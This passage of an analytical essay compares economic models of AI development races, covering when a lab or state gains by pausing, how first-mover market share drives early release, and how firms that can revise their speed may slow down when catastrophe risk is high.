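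If one lab alone delayed by six weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 31% on the higher estimate and by about a third of a percentage point on the lower one. The loss from Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore be several times larger under one assumption than under the other, even though Gan's calibration fits both equally well.

### When holding back also lowers the risk

In the first model, an actor that holds back alone does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, instead assume that a state that pauses puts safety first and moves more slowly, but can still win without causing a catastrophe. They assume that a state that races and wins causes one 15% of the time.

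In one formal model of the race, a state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of winning if the two states are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Pausing reduces the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. So the worse a catastrophe would be, the less the state loses by pausing, and if the catastrophe would be bad enough, the state gains by pausing.

The table shows how large the loss from a catastrophe has to be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The first and last rows use thresholds stated in the preprint, and the middle row applies the risk-dominance test to the preprint's payoffs.

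| Cost of catastrophe above which... | Winner takes everything | Winner's advantage of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A joint pause is stable | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Restraint is risk dominant | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Pausing is better even if the rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues name the resulting kinds of race. Preemption, where both states race, lies below the figures in the table's top row. Trust, the stag hunt, lies between the top and bottom rows. Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does, lies above the bottom row. A smaller advantage for the winner gives the loser less to fear and lowers every figure in the table, which makes a joint pause easier to sustain and less risky to attempt.

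The remaining kind, Subversion, requires a large gap between the states. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice and a 62% chance when it pauses while the other races. The leader then prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, if a catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The trailing state keeps racing unless a catastrophe is more than 3.6 times as bad, because racing is its best hope of overtaking. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader therefore pauses alone and is better off than if it had raced.

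The 15% risk is loosely based on surveys of experts. The winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology are assumptions, and the results are very sensitive to the uncertainty. Doubling it raises the lone pauser's chance of winning from 18% to 32%, which lowers the bottom-left figure in the table from 8.9 to 2.2. The Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its researchers have a reason to prefer assumptions that make pausing look attractive. The preprint does show that a state can do better by pausing alone, even in a winner-take-all race.

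In Gan's model, a lone actor can also reduce the danger, because any lab's AI can cause a catastrophe, even if that lab isn't in the lead. If one of the three labs cuts research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same pace would achieve. But the payoff formula implies that the restrained lab ends up only about a fifth worse off than if it had raced, because it gives up nearly all chance of winning the prize but the rest of its business is much more likely to survive. A milder cut, to 10% of its computing power, would leave it at most about 3% worse off.

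Those losses depend on a very high assumed risk, and they would be larger if the other labs didn't slow down in response. But they still show how much the first model can overstate the loss by assuming that only the winner's AI is dangerous.

### When the first to launch takes most of the market

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies deciding when to release a finished AI system. Their products get better and safer the longer they wait, but the first to launch takes a fixed share of the market, which is 70% in the worked example. Qi assumes this figure and leaves calibration to future research.

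In the example, competition pushes the first launch so early that the other company loses nothing by waiting. A company without a rival would launch after 2.4 units of time, when its product had reached 91% of its potential quality. With a rival, the first launch comes at 0.38, when quality is only 32%. Having 70% of the market for the poor product and having 30% of the market for the good one later are each worth about 0.21.

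Qi concludes that both companies launch at 0.38, but by the model's own formula they would then split the market and earn only 0.15 each. Either would do better to let its rival go first, so P − S is negative at that point. If the rival launches at 1.0, a company gets 0.29 by launching at the same time and 0.21 by waiting, so waiting reduces its payoff by about a quarter. The loss from waiting therefore depends on both the first mover's market share and how much the product would improve with more time.

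The assumption of a permanent 70% share fits the early chatbot market better than the later one, in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI. If customers in the model could switch, a company would have less reason to rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that the follower's market share is close to zero. Under that assumption, a company that waits loses almost the whole market, however good its product becomes.

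Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period before release could leave customers with a worse and less safe product. If companies can't improve a model during the wait, they have an incentive to declare it finished sooner. The problem disappears if they can keep working on the model until the wait ends.

### When an actor can change its mind

In most of the models so far, each actor chooses once and cannot revise the choice. Real developers can pause, watch their rivals and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

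In this model, a firm that falls behind earns less while it is behind, but it doesn't lose a final prize and may be able to catch up. When the danger is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival has caught up, while the follower races. The follower's loss is temporary because the leader also fears disaster.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, the firms slow down, and at intermediate risk either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh assume the form of the profits and don't estimate them from real companies, so they can't say which case describes the AI industry.

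They also consider what happens if a firm can hide its newest capabilities for a while before deploying them. The longer it can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This is a problem for developers that withhold finished models for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. A rival that sees only the models on sale can't tell whether the developer has slowed its research or only its releases.
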